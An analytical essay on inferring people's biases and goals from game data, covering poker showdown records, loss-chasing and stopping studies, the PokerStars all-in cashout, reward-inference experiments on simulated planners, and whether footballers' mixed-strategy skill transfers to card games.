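Players who stay in until the end of a poker hand show their cards in a showdown. But when Cigital, a software consultancy, examined 103 million hands of Texas hold'em from the website PokerStars, it found that 75.7% ended without a showdown because all but one player had folded. Public records of those hands contain the bets but none of the private cards. Showdowns also leave the cards of folded players hidden. The player whose cards would have made the best hand won only 50.3% of showdowns and had already folded in the rest.

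The hands that reach a showdown are not a random sample. Suppose that on the last betting round a player holds a worthless hand 100 times, bets 40 of them as bluffs and checks the other 60. The true bluffing rate is 40%. The opponent never bets after a check, so all 60 checked hands reach a showdown, but the opponent calls only half of the bluffs. The record then shows 20 bluffs and 60 checks, which gives a bluffing rate of 25%. If b is the true bluffing rate and c is how often the opponent calls,

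apparent rate = bc / (bc + 1 − b)

| Opponent calls | Bluffs shown | Checked hands shown | Apparent bluffing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of bluffs | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| 50% of bluffs | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| 75% of bluffs | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| All bluffs | 40 | 60 | 40% |

The player plays the same way in every row, but a researcher who relied on showdowns would conclude that the player has a foolish habit of bluffing most against the opponents who call most. Showdowns can also overstate the bluffing rate. If the player folds worthless hands instead of checking them, as in Blind Stealing, the only worthless hands at a showdown are bluffs, and the apparent rate is 100%.

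The share of bluffs among called bets is more reliable. Suppose the same player also bets 60 strong hands, and the opponent again calls half the time. The record then contains 30 strong hands and 20 bluffs, so 40% of the called bets were bluffs, the same as for all 100 bets. The two shares match because the opponent decides whether to call without seeing the player's cards. They can differ if the player makes larger bets when bluffing and the opponent calls large bets less often, so the researcher would then need to analyse each bet size separately.

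On the last betting round, a researcher can also correct the bluffing rate by dividing the 20 visible bluffs by the calling rate of 0.5, which gives the true total of 40. With several rounds, a player may bluff once, get called and give up on the next round, so the researcher needs to know how often each kind of hand reaches a showdown. This makes the correction circular, because that frequency depends on the strategy the researcher is trying to estimate.

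Researchers can avoid the problem with better data. Players' own account records show their cards in every hand, including hands they folded. Researchers can also choose the cards themselves. Palomaki and colleagues (2016), in *Machiavelli as a poker mate*, gave 490 people realistic poker tasks where they decided whether to bluff. People who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, made larger bluffs than low scorers but did not bluff more often. In showdown records, the high scorers might have seemed to bluff less, because large bluffs tend to get fewer calls.

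### Belief or goal

Even a complete record of the cards would not contain the players' beliefs. Armstrong illustrates this with an example devised by Xavier O'Rourke. Alice has four tens on the last round of a hold'em hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the one combination of private cards that gives him a straight flush. Bob has played very confidently and has just raised. Alice can only call or fold.

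She may think Bob almost certainly lacks the winning pair, or his confidence may have convinced her that he has it. She may want to win money, or she may want to put Bob in a good mood by losing to him because she finds him attractive.

| Alice's belief | She wants money | She wants to lose to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob has the weaker hand | Call | Fold |
| Bob has the stronger hand | Fold | Call |

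Each action fits two combinations of belief and goal, so observing it doesn't rule out either belief or either goal. But the combinations are not equally likely, because the deck limits what a sensible player can believe. Alice can see seven cards, which leaves 990 pairs that Bob might hold, and only one of them beats her. If she wants money and faces the earlier choice of paying $100 for a chance at $300, she should fold only if she thinks the chance that Bob has that pair is above 75%. For the chance to be that high, Bob would have to be about 3,000 times as likely to play this way with the winning pair as he is, on average, with the other pairs. If he were 50 times as likely, the chance would be only about 5%.

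A call therefore almost certainly means that Alice wants money and thinks she is ahead. A fold is harder to interpret, since she may have badly misjudged Bob or may want to lose.

Armstrong doubts that more evidence would settle the matter. Alice may have played hard all evening so that Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent, and people have reasons to lie about both attraction and poker strategy. Letting her raise would provide more information, but it would also add to the beliefs and motives that could explain her choice.

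This is a fair description of a single hand, but a long record could help more than Armstrong suggests. If Alice wants money and always overestimates Bob, she should fold her weak hands to him as well as her strong ones. If she wants to lose to him, she should fold her best hands and call with her worst. A researcher who can see the cards she folded could distinguish these patterns in a few dozen hands. The record could not reveal a wish that lasted only one hand, so the researcher has to assume that her goal and her way of judging Bob are fairly stable.

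That assumption is especially doubtful in research on whether a recent win or loss changes the player. A big loss may make someone more willing to gamble, but it may also change what they believe about their opponents.

### Play after a big win or loss

Researchers can work around hidden cards by counting how often a player chooses to put money into the pot. The dealer shuffles between hands, so a player's cards are as good on average after a loss as after a win. If a player chooses to put money in more often after losing, better cards cannot be the reason.

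Smith, Levere and Kurtzman (2009), in *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, applied this idea to experienced players on the website Full Tilt. They compared each player's style after losing a big pot with the same player's style after winning one, which ruled out permanent differences between people. Players were typically less cautious after a big loss. The Irrelevant Investor, an investment blog, quotes a book by Allison Schrager on what is probably the same study. According to that account, the study covered more than 500,000 hands, and about two thirds of players were looser after a loss than after a win. If wins and losses had no effect on style, the proportion would be about half.

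Smith and colleagues attribute the change to the break-even effect, in which people who are behind take risks for a chance to get back to zero. Eil and Lien (2014), in *Staying ahead and getting even*, looked for the same effect over whole sessions, using Full Tilt data to estimate how a player's running result affected the chance of quitting. Players who were losing tended to keep playing and became more aggressive, while players who were ahead reduced their effort and risk.

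Only the behaviour of losing players fits the theory of loss aversion that Eil and Lien describe. In that theory, people judge results against a reference point, such as their money at the start of the session, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. They should be most cautious near the reference point and take more risk as they move away from it in either direction. Players who were ahead instead took less risk as their winnings grew. Eil and Lien compare them with workers who ease off after earning enough for the day.

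Opponents could produce some of the same patterns even if the player has no bias. These studies used cash games, in which players can join or leave between hands. Lambrecht (2023), in *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping*, gives the example of a player who wins all of a weak opponent's chips. The opponent leaves, so the player has less reason to stay. If the player loses instead, the weak opponent is still there and the game is still worth playing. The player therefore has a good reason to quit after wins and continue after losses.

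Having more or fewer chips after a big pot can also change which hands are worth playing. The other players may respond to what they have just seen, for instance by calling more often after catching someone in a large bluff. Opponents may therefore play differently after a player's wins than after their losses, even though the shuffle makes the cards comparable.

### Stopping between matches

Lambrecht (revised 2025) reduced these problems by studying two-player tournaments on PokerStars. Both players pay the same entry fee, start with the same number of chips and play until one has them all. The next match starts with new chips and a different opponent, so someone who has lost three matches in a row begins the fourth in the same strategic position as someone who has won three.

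Lambrecht selected the most active 1% of players in each of three formats between November 2016 and February 2017, and treated a break of more than an hour as the end of a session. Lambrecht then tested each player separately to see whether they were more likely to stop when behind or when ahead.

| Format | Entry fee | Players | Stopped more when ahead | Stopped more when behind | No clear pattern |
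|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.50 | 148 | 18.2% | 11.5% | 70.3% |
| Fast | $3.50 | 383 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 81.2% |
| Fast | $60 | 92 | 13.0% | 1.1% | 85.9% |

The tests used a 1% significance level, so about six of the 623 results should have shown a pattern by chance. But 129 did, with 78 players stopping more readily when ahead and 51 when behind. Averaging over all players would have hidden these opposite habits, as it would have for the callers in Blind Stealing.

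The players with no clear pattern may have weaker habits that the test missed. Lambrecht simulated players with 100 sessions each. Some were 10 percentage points more likely to continue when behind than when ahead, and others the reverse. The test detected only 35% to 41% of these players. When the gap was 20 points, it detected at least 96%.

Stopping according to the score does not by itself lower a player's average profit. Suppose a player has an even chance in every match, pays no fee, and stops when one match ahead or four behind. They finish one match ahead in 80% of sessions and four behind in 20%, for an average of zero. The habit produces many small gains and a few larger losses. Lambrecht found this tendency in the real session profits of players who stopped when ahead, and the opposite tendency in those who stopped when behind.

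The habit becomes costly if people play worse while chasing a loss. Players who tended to stop when ahead were stronger than average but, unlike the other players, they won less often when behind. Lambrecht's estimates imply that their chance of winning a match fell from about 53.7% to 52.9%. Winning players' profit margins are small because PokerStars keeps between 2% and 6% of the prize money, so this fall reduced expected profit by roughly 30% to 50%.

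Lambrecht suggests that losing players may become too optimistic or less disciplined. But the same drop could appear even if losing did not affect how anyone plays. On days when players are tired, they are more likely both to fall behind and to lose the next match. Those who continue when behind play more matches on such days than those who stop. The drop was also no longer statistically significant when Lambrecht counted a session as over only after a two-hour break.

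Stopping when behind has other possible explanations. Lambrecht found it more often among weaker players, who may have less money in their accounts and may not want to transfer more. A player may also reasonably take a run of losses as a sign that the people playing at that hour are too strong.

Evidence on the total cost of chasing losses is mixed. The first version of the study, *More skill, less bias?* (2023), reported that players who chased losses earned more than unbiased players. The revised analysis adjusted for skill and the number of matches, and found no significant difference in profit.

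### A program that seems to react

Researchers can check such methods using a program with no emotions and no memory of the last hand. Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Rational AI*, compared the poker program Pluribus with the 13 professionals it faced over 10,000 hands. They sorted decisions to play or fold before the first shared cards by whether the player had won, lost or had a neutral result in the previous hand. A result was neutral if at most the forced bets were won or lost.

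Haaf and colleagues then fitted quantal response with an added parameter for risk aversion, ω. A payoff v has the value

u(v) = v^(1 − ω) / (1 − ω)

At ω = 0, only the average payoff matters, and a higher ω means more caution. As before, a higher λ means choices follow value more closely.

| Player | Parameter | After a neutral result | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | Risk aversion, ω | 0.44 | 1.21 | 0.43 |
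| Professionals | Risk aversion, ω | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Pluribus | Precision, λ | 20 | 119 | 15 |
| Professionals | Precision, λ | 12 | 7 | 6 |

Taken literally, the findings mean that the professionals became bolder and less precise after both wins and losses, while Pluribus became far more cautious and six times as precise after a loss. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and does not adapt to its opponents, according to Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built it, although Haaf and colleagues speculate that it might adjust itself after a surprising result. In the first betting round, it normally follows a plan computed before the match. Every hand also began with the same number of chips, so the previous hand's result could not affect the program's choices through its chip count.

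A fixed strategy can still fold at a different rate after a loss, because the situations may differ. If the human players bet differently after beating Pluribus, it will fold a different share of its hands. Seat position may also affect the rate. The player in the big blind has already put in a forced bet, so they have more reason to stay in the hand, and they move to the small blind for the next one. Hands that follow a win or loss may therefore include an unusual number played from the small blind.

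Haaf and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by estimating the chance of winning from the player's cards and seat. Their model predicted the result correctly only 58% of the time. Two other models, which estimated the size of wins and losses, explained 47% and 31% of the variation. Errors in these estimates can appear as changes in ω or λ. The professionals folded more often after a win or loss than after a neutral result, even though the fitted model implied they were less cautious.

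The reported precision is misleading as well. The standard deviations come from 35 runs of the fitting procedure on the same data, so they show that the procedure kept finding similar answers, but not how much those answers would vary with another 10,000 hands. Pooling the professionals is also a problem because players who enter many hands win and lose more pots, so their decisions make up a larger share of those made after a win or loss, even if nobody changes how they play.

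The analysis produces a false reaction for Pluribus, whose estimated ω changed more than four times as much after a loss as the professionals' did. The human change therefore cannot count as evidence of emotion until a better analysis makes the program's change disappear. Subtracting one change from the other would not correct the error, because the program and the people faced different situations. A researcher could instead run the same analysis on thousands of hands played between fixed programs to measure how large a reaction it produces when none exists.

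### Insurance with the odds on the screen

The cleanest way to deal with hidden cards and beliefs is to study a choice made after the cards are revealed. *Skewness Preferences* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider, 2024) studies such a choice, the "all-in cashout" that PokerStars introduced in August 2019. When two players remain and one has bet all their chips, no more betting is possible, so both reveal their private cards and the cards still to be dealt decide the winner. Each player can then let the hand continue or take the cashout, a safe payment worth 99% of their expected winnings.

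Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues analysed 4,450,585 of these choices, made by 83,219 players between January 2020 and June 2021 in Omaha, a relative of hold'em in which each player has four private cards. In one example, the pot is $2.79 after the site's fee and one card is still to come. The player who is behind needs a heart, and eight of the 40 unseen cards are hearts, so the chance of winning is 20%. The screen shows this chance, the pot and the safe payment, and the player has 12 seconds to choose.

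| | Player who is behind | Player who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 20% | 80% |
| Expected winnings | $0.56 | $2.23 |
| Safe payment | $0.55 | $2.21 |
| Standard deviation of winnings | $1.12 | $1.12 |
| Skewness | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Skewness measures how lopsided a gamble is. A right-skewed gamble, such as a lottery ticket, has a small chance of an unusually good result. A left-skewed gamble has a small chance of an unusually bad one, like owning a house that might burn down. For a gamble that pays a fixed amount with probability π and otherwise nothing,

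skewness = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π))

The two players in a showdown always face gambles with the same variance and opposite skewness. A researcher can therefore compare them to see the effect of skewness at equal variance, although their expected winnings still differ.

Players took the safe payment in 20.0% of left-skewed cases, where they were the favourite, and 14.2% of right-skewed ones. The payment costs 1% of expected winnings, which is about 2.2 cents for the favourite in the example and 0.6 cents for the other player. If the choices reflected only random error around the money values, favourites would have insured less often, because insuring cost them more.

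Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues then compared choices while holding expected value and variance constant. Raising skewness by one standard deviation lowered the chance of insuring by 2.3 percentage points. The estimate was the same when they compared each player's choices only with that player's other choices. Variance, the usual measure of risk, had almost no effect. The next table gives the effect of skewness by group.

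| Choices included | Fall in the chance of insuring, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 2.3 |
| Players with up to 421 showdowns | 1.3 |
| Players with more than 421 showdowns | 3.3 |
| Experienced players who lost money overall | About 5 |
| Experienced players who made money overall | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Pots over $100 | 1.6 to 1.9 |

Unfamiliarity with the game is a poor explanation for the effect, which was stronger among experienced players. However, it was weakest among experienced players who made money, which fits the idea that ignoring skewness helps in the long run.

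Insuring as the favourite and gambling as the underdog at every stake is inconsistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The theory assumes that each amount of money has a fixed worth to a person, who weights it by its probability. Leaving aside the 1% fee, suppose that someone with a 60% chance of winning always prefers the average payoff to the gamble. They prefer $60 to a 60% chance of $100, and $36 to a 60% chance of $60, so they must also prefer $36 to a 36% chance of $100. By the same reasoning, they should insure when their chance of winning is 22%, and so on down to the longest shots.

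The observed pattern is less extreme than this. Most players declined insurance whether they were ahead or behind, and the two groups differed only in how often they accepted it. Expected utility theory allows a mild liking for right-skewed gambles, which could produce a difference in the same direction if people also make random errors. But the average gamble had an expected value of only $62, and at such stakes the theory predicts a much smaller effect for anyone with ordinary savings.

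### Skewness or loss aversion

Loss aversion could also explain why favourites insure more. A player with an 80% chance of winning who takes the safe payment usually gets back more than they put into the pot, while a player with a 20% chance who takes it usually locks in a loss. If people hate accepting a certain loss, underdogs will gamble even if they do not care about skewness.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues separated the two by using the money that folded players had left in the pot. Suppose the pot is $100, ignoring the site's fee, and a player has a 45% chance of winning, so the safe payment is $44.55. If the two remaining players put in $50 each, insuring locks in a loss of $5.45. If they put in $40 each and folded players put in the other $20, insuring locks in a gain of $4.55. The gamble has the same skewness in both cases.

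Among players with a 30% to 50% chance of winning, 18.2% insured when doing so locked in a gain and 13.3% when it locked in a loss. In the full data, a locked-in loss lowered the chance of insuring by 2.5 points, with expected value, variance and skewness held constant. The effect of skewness fell from 2.3 points to 0.9 but remained clear. Much of the apparent taste for skewness was therefore probably loss aversion.

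The exact split is less certain. Insurance is more likely to bring a gain when a player's chances are close to 50%, so the players facing a gain and those facing a loss had slightly different odds. The analysis also assumes that each unit of skewness has the same effect. If the true relationship is curved, the estimate for loss aversion may include some of the effect of skewness, or vice versa.

### What the cashout leaves out

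The displayed odds remove most of the uncertainty about what players knew, but not about how they used that knowledge. A player who sees "20%" and lets the hand continue may be treating the chance as higher than it is, or may understand it perfectly and enjoy the suspense. Some apparent risk-taking may also be inattention, because a player who does nothing for 12 seconds automatically keeps the gamble. Possible ties are a smaller concern. They make the displayed odds a simplification, but only 6.6% of showdowns ended in a split pot, and excluding those barely changed the results.

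The offer is always 99% of expected winnings, so a refusal shows that the player valued the gamble at more than that, but not how much more. Varying the offer between 90% and 110% would show how much money people will give up for the gamble they prefer.

The study's larger limitation is that it leaves out nearly everything that makes poker difficult. When the safe payment is offered, nobody can bluff, judge an opponent's range or exploit a weakness. The results therefore show a preference for particular gambles, but not whether that preference affects the decisions that led to the showdown.

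A researcher could use the cashout to study those earlier decisions. Suppose a player calls a large bet with a 20% chance of completing a flush, and a solver rates the call as a small mistake. The player may have misjudged the opponent, or may like long shots. The same player's cashout choices show how strongly they favour long shots when the odds are on the screen. If that preference is too weak to explain the call, a mistaken belief becomes more likely. The comparison assumes that the preference is the same in both situations. It would also need better records, because the hand histories show private cards only for players who reached the showdown, and so omit the cards from similar hands that the player folded.

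## Using a measured bias outside the game

The cashout comparison uses a preference measured in one poker decision to explain another. Some researchers hope to go much further by learning how a person decides when the goal is known, then using this to infer what the person wants when the goal is unknown. For instance, a search budget inferred from someone's chess games might help explain why they took a poor route through an unfamiliar city.

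A correct model of a person's bias can help an observer learn a lot about what the person values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they value more, so their path doesn't show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and goes up for one reward or down for the other, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell their preference from the first step.

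### Learning a planner from known goals

Shah and colleagues tested this approach on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids. Each grid had walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty, and a step sometimes went sideways by accident. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot identify both the planner and the rewards, so Shah and colleagues needed to assume that each simulated person planned the same way in every grid. They also assumed either that the researcher knew the rewards in some grids or that the person was close to optimal.

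The version with known rewards has two stages:

1. Take 7,000 grids with known rewards. Adjust a neural network until it reproduces the person's policy when given a grid and its rewards. The network is now a model of the planner.
2. Hold the network fixed and turn to 1,000 new grids with unknown rewards. Guess the rewards in each grid, compare the network's policy with the person's, and adjust the guess to reduce the difference. Repeat until the two policies match as closely as possible.

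If f is the network, θ its settings, w a grid, r the rewards and π the person's policy, the stages are

θ* = the θ that minimises the total mismatch between f(w, r; θ) and π over the known grids

r* = the r that minimises the mismatch between f(w, r; θ*) and π in a new grid

The other version uses no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then uses that network to estimate the rewards in 8,000 grids, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Starting from an optimal planner builds in the assumption that the person is close to optimal. Without this first step, the method recovered only 2.6% of the available reward, since it had no other way to determine whether the person was seeking the rewards or avoiding them.

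One simulated person planned optimally and five had biases. Two of these overvalued immediate rewards. The "naive" one did not foresee its own temptation, while the "sophisticated" one foresaw it and planned around it. The myopic person looked only a few steps ahead. The overconfident person overestimated the chance that a step would go as intended, and the underconfident person underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose by quantal response.

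Shah and colleagues scored each method by finding the best plan for the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned. The next table shows averages of their results.

| Model of the planner | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes quantal response | 75% | 85% | 80% |
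| Network, learned with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal choice | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Among the networks, the one that learned the planner did best overall, but most of its advantage came from coping with the simulated people's random errors. When they made none, a network that ignored their biases did just as well as one that had learned them. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who still ends up on the best square has shown the observer nearly everything that matters. The exact calculation did better than the network, which only approximates planning. For the optimal person, this approximation reduced the score from 98% to 87%.

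The best evidence for learning a bias comes from the noisy people who overvalued immediate rewards. The method with known rewards scored about 99% on both types, compared with 77% and 75% for the network that assumed quantal response. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the loss in accuracy from using an approximate planner outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their table supports this for people without noise. The exact calculation did badly for noisy people, though it might have done much better if it had included the right amount of noise.

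Predicting people's actions accurately is not enough to show that a model has found what they want. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards and tested how well each method predicted the optimal person's next steps. The version with known rewards was right 62% of the time. The version without the optimal start was right 72% of the time, even though it had recovered almost none of the true reward.

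Shah and colleagues call their tasks simple and their assumption of a constant bias very strong. They expect real people to have different biases in different tasks, because many rules of thumb apply only to one kind of problem. Their network could learn how behaviour changes with the goal because each of the 7,000 training grids had its own rewards. This would be harder with chess, where nearly every game has the same goal. Games that a player must win or only needs to draw add some variety, as do poker tournaments with different prizes.

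### Later methods and human data

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without the planner. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every simulated person and matched or beat the method with known rewards in all twelve cases. It also worked when the behaviour only hinted at the goal. In one task, a simulated robot arm reached towards where an object should go without picking it up. A second program, trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures, closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a program trained on the true rewards.

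The method works only on the kind of behaviour it was trained on, so a network trained on chess moves could not interpret someone's choice of career. An explicit model of a bias is more likely to apply to a new task, because the researcher can specify which part of it should stay the same.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) builds a model of this kind for drivers who notice some objects and plan as if the others did not exist. A driver tends to notice an object if doing so improves the plan enough to justify the effort, but may also be biased towards or against noticing certain objects, such as ice. With the rewards known, Banerjee and colleagues estimated three such biases for 1,000 simulated drivers, using 125 routes per driver. The estimates were good for ice and traffic cones but worse for parked cars, because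 hitting a parked car was penalized so heavily that drivers usually noticed one whatever their bias. A bias can therefore be hard to measure where it would do the most harm.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried explaining the behaviour without a bias, by assuming that drivers noticed everything and might enjoy driving on ice. The drivers' routes crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the best-fitting model without a bias produced routes that crossed mainly one of them and sometimes failed to reach the destination. In a more realistic simulator, 12 minutes of driving were enough to estimate a driver's biases. But the drivers were programs that followed the model's own rules, and Banerjee and colleagues call validation on human behaviour an important next step.

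Research with people has focused on the first half of the proposal. Schwarzer and colleagues cite five studies from 2017 to 2023 in which people performed tasks with known goals and researchers estimated their skill, precision or beliefs about how the task worked. Using such estimates to infer goals is risky if the model of the person is even slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proved that when actions are continuous, a tiny error in that model can produce a huge error in the inferred rewards. The paper's experiments included human demonstrations.

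A measured bias may also be a product of the model used to measure it. When people repeatedly choose between two options with uncertain payoffs, researchers often find that they learn more from good news than from bad, and more from outcomes that confirm their choice. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted the usual learning model to a simulated agent that updated its beliefs by the laws of probability, and found the same two biases. The paper also compares the two explanations, biased learning and correct updating, on choices from an earlier human experiment and proposes new experiments to distinguish them. The same bias could therefore appear in two tasks only because a researcher fitted the same wrong model to both.

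### Footballers in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether strategic behaviour carries over between settings by studying experts who need to be unpredictable. In a football penalty, the kicker has to vary the side he aims for and the goalkeeper the side he dives to. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) asked whether professionals who do this well on the pitch also do it well in a card game.

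They used two games. The first had two actions per player and payoffs based on success rates in real penalties. The second, devised by Barry O'Neill, was new to everyone. Each player chooses a joker or one of three other cards. The first player wins if both choose the joker or if they choose two different non-joker cards. Otherwise the second player wins. If the second player chooses the joker with probability q and the other cards equally often, the first player wins with probability q by choosing the joker and 2(1 − q)/3 by choosing any other card. These probabilities are equal when q = 0.4, so in equilibrium each player chooses the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20% of the time.

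The Spanish professional footballers chose the four options in O'Neill's game 39.8%, 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4% of the time. Their sequences of choices also passed tests for randomness, while college students played far from equilibrium. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the footballers had transferred their skill from the pitch to the laboratory.

Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, could not reproduce this. They tested students, bridge professionals, poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker and 32 people from three American soccer clubs, nearly all professional players. The poker players were strong, earning an average of about $120,000 a year from poker. O'Neill's game was the same as in the earlier study apart from the design of the cards, but the two-action game had an equilibrium of two thirds red and one third black. Students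 played red 61% of the time and poker players only 56%.

Individual choices differed even more between the studies. The next table shows the share of players whose frequencies were more than about 10 percentage points from equilibrium.

| Players | Game | First role | Second role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker players (Levitt and colleagues) | Two actions | 75% | 57% |
| American footballers (Levitt and colleagues) | O'Neill's | 63% | 25% |
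| Spanish footballers (Palacios-Huerta and Volij) | Two actions | 0% | 0% |
| Spanish footballers (Palacios-Huerta and Volij) | O'Neill's | 5% overall | 5% overall |

The poker players might have departed from equilibrium because they expected weak opponents. To check, Levitt and colleagues had some of them play a computer and told them it would exploit any departure from correct play. They still did not play the equilibrium. Others faced a computer that chose each action equally often. In the two-action game, the best reply would have won 75% of the money, but the poker players won 51%.

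In the replication, the Americans played 75 rounds in each of two roles, against teammates and in their locker rooms, while the Spanish players had played 200 rounds in one role. Levitt and colleagues do not know whether any of these differences explains the gap. Few professional footballers take penalties in matches, so some of the Americans may have had little relevant skill to transfer.

Wooders (2010) reanalyzed the Spanish data in *Does Experience Teach?* and found that the footballers' play was too regular. Someone who chooses the joker at random 40% of the time will rarely choose it exactly 80 times in 200 rounds. The standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so roughly a third of players should miss 40% by more than that, but too many of the professionals were close to 40%. Those who overplayed a card in the first half also tended to underplay it in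 the second. They may have been keeping a rough count and correcting imbalances, which an observant opponent could exploit. On each of these tests, the students came closer to equilibrium play than the professionals.

Even perfect play in the laboratory would not prove that the skill came from football. Okano (2014), in *Reexamination of Teams Play in Mixed-Strategy Game Experiment*, analysed O'Neill's game as played by pairs of students who could discuss each choice. Only 3 of 36 pairs differed significantly from the equilibrium frequencies, compared with 8 of 36 students playing alone and about 2 expected by chance. The pairs also did not show the excessive regularity of the Spanish footballers, so talking to a partner apparently improved the students' play more than years of professional football improved the footballers' play.

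### When the context is familiar

Levitt and colleagues think the players failed to connect the card games with their work. They asked 12 of the footballers whether the game reminded them of any other, and none mentioned penalties. When they asked another 20 directly about penalties, only five said outright that the game was comparable.

A familiar setting may help people make the connection. Van Essen and Wooders gave Blind Stealing the rules and vocabulary of real poker for this reason, and found that people who bet aggressively online also bet aggressively in the laboratory. They cite an experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1999) in which describing a game in realistic terms helped Chinese managers play strategically but made little difference to students. The description seems to have helped the managers by reminding them of what they already knew.

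A bias that is absent in one setting can also appear in another. Levitt and colleagues describe research on the winner's curse, the tendency to overpay in an auction because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimates the prize. Professional bidders avoided it in their usual roles but often showed it in unfamiliar ones. A researcher would therefore have missed the bias by studying them only at work, or wrongly expected it to cost them money there by studying them only in the laboratory.

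The football dispute is about a skill, and a bias could transfer more easily than a skill. Someone might have to recognise a penalty kick to use what they know about penalties, but they can stop searching too soon without recognising the situation. The poker result is some evidence that a habit can transfer between similar settings, but it does not show that an aggressive poker player also drives or invests aggressively.

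### From players to people

People choose to play chess and poker, and those who play badly or dislike the risk often stop. The studies with the most data per person narrow the group further. Salant and Spenkuch excluded each player's first thousand endgame choices, and Lambrecht kept only the most active 1%. Practice may have removed biases common among beginners, or created habits that other people lack. Findings about these players may not apply even to occasional players, let alone people who never play.

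Games also give unusually clear feedback. A chess player learns the result within hours and can use an engine to find the moves that decided it, but someone who chooses a career never sees how the alternatives would have gone. If feedback weakens a bias, measurements from a game will underestimate its strength elsewhere. Luck makes small mistakes in poker hard to notice, so poker's feedback is less helpful and may be closer to that of ordinary life.

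The stakes in these games are usually small. Levitt and colleagues paid students 25 cents and professionals a dollar for each round they won. People may think harder about a mortgage, but they may also be more anxious, so researchers cannot assume that higher stakes reduce every bias. The poker cashout data offer a limited check, since the effect of skewness was somewhat weaker in pots over $100 but did not disappear.

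Many serious players now train with the same engines and solvers that researchers use as references. A player who has memorised an engine's opening moves will look unbiased in the opening, but may capture too readily in the first unfamiliar position. Researchers may then wrongly predict that this player will show good judgement in a new task. They can reduce this problem by leaving out positions that the player has probably studied, or by using Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces so that memorised openings don't help.

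### A test of transfer

To find out whether a bias carries over, a researcher has to measure it in one task and predict the same person's choices in another. The test could go as follows:

1. Estimate each person's bias from half of their games, and check that it predicts their choices in the other half. A bias that does not last within the game is unlikely to transfer.
2. Choose a second task with a known payoff in which the bias and random error predict different choices.
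3. Write down the predicted probability of every choice before anyone performs the second task, along with the rule for converting the estimate from one task's scale to the other's.
4. Make the same predictions with quantal response alone. Use practice rounds to set its precision for the new task, and give the bias model the same precision.
5. Compare the two models on the new choices. Include a third model that gives everyone the group's average bias, to see whether measuring individuals was worthwhile.
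6. Repeat the test with tasks that look less and less like the game.

Suppose a poker player takes more risks after losing. In the second task, the player repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a gamble. To account for any general liking for risk, the researcher first runs practice rounds with no earlier loss and adjusts the sure payment until the player gambles half the time. If the player's risky choices in poker were only random errors, the player should still gamble 50% of the time after a loss. The model fitted to the poker records predicts 70%.

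A fair way to compare the predictions is to add up the logarithms of the probabilities that each model assigned to the player's choices. The model with the total closer to zero predicted the choices better. The next table shows possible results for 100 choices after losses.

| Gambles taken | Bias model | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | −61.1 | −69.3 |
| 65 | −65.3 | −69.3 |
| 60 | −69.6 | −69.3 |
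| 55 | −73.8 | −69.3 |

With 65 gambles, the choices are about 54 times as likely under the bias model as under random error. With 55, the player may still have a slight bias in the expected direction, but the poker estimate is so much larger that ignoring the bias would give better predictions. If a study checked only the direction of the bias, the result with 55 gambles would still count as a success.

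Because a model can predict choices well and still get the goal wrong, the last stage should test the inference of goals directly. The researcher could pay some participants according to their total winnings and others only if they finish above a target, then hide the payment rules from a colleague who analyses the choices. People who need to reach a target have good reason to gamble when they are behind, so they will look much like people who chase losses. An analyst who allows only for random error will often confuse the two. If the poker estimates help the analyst distinguish these groups, the estimates are useful for inferring goals, at least in choices about small amounts of money.
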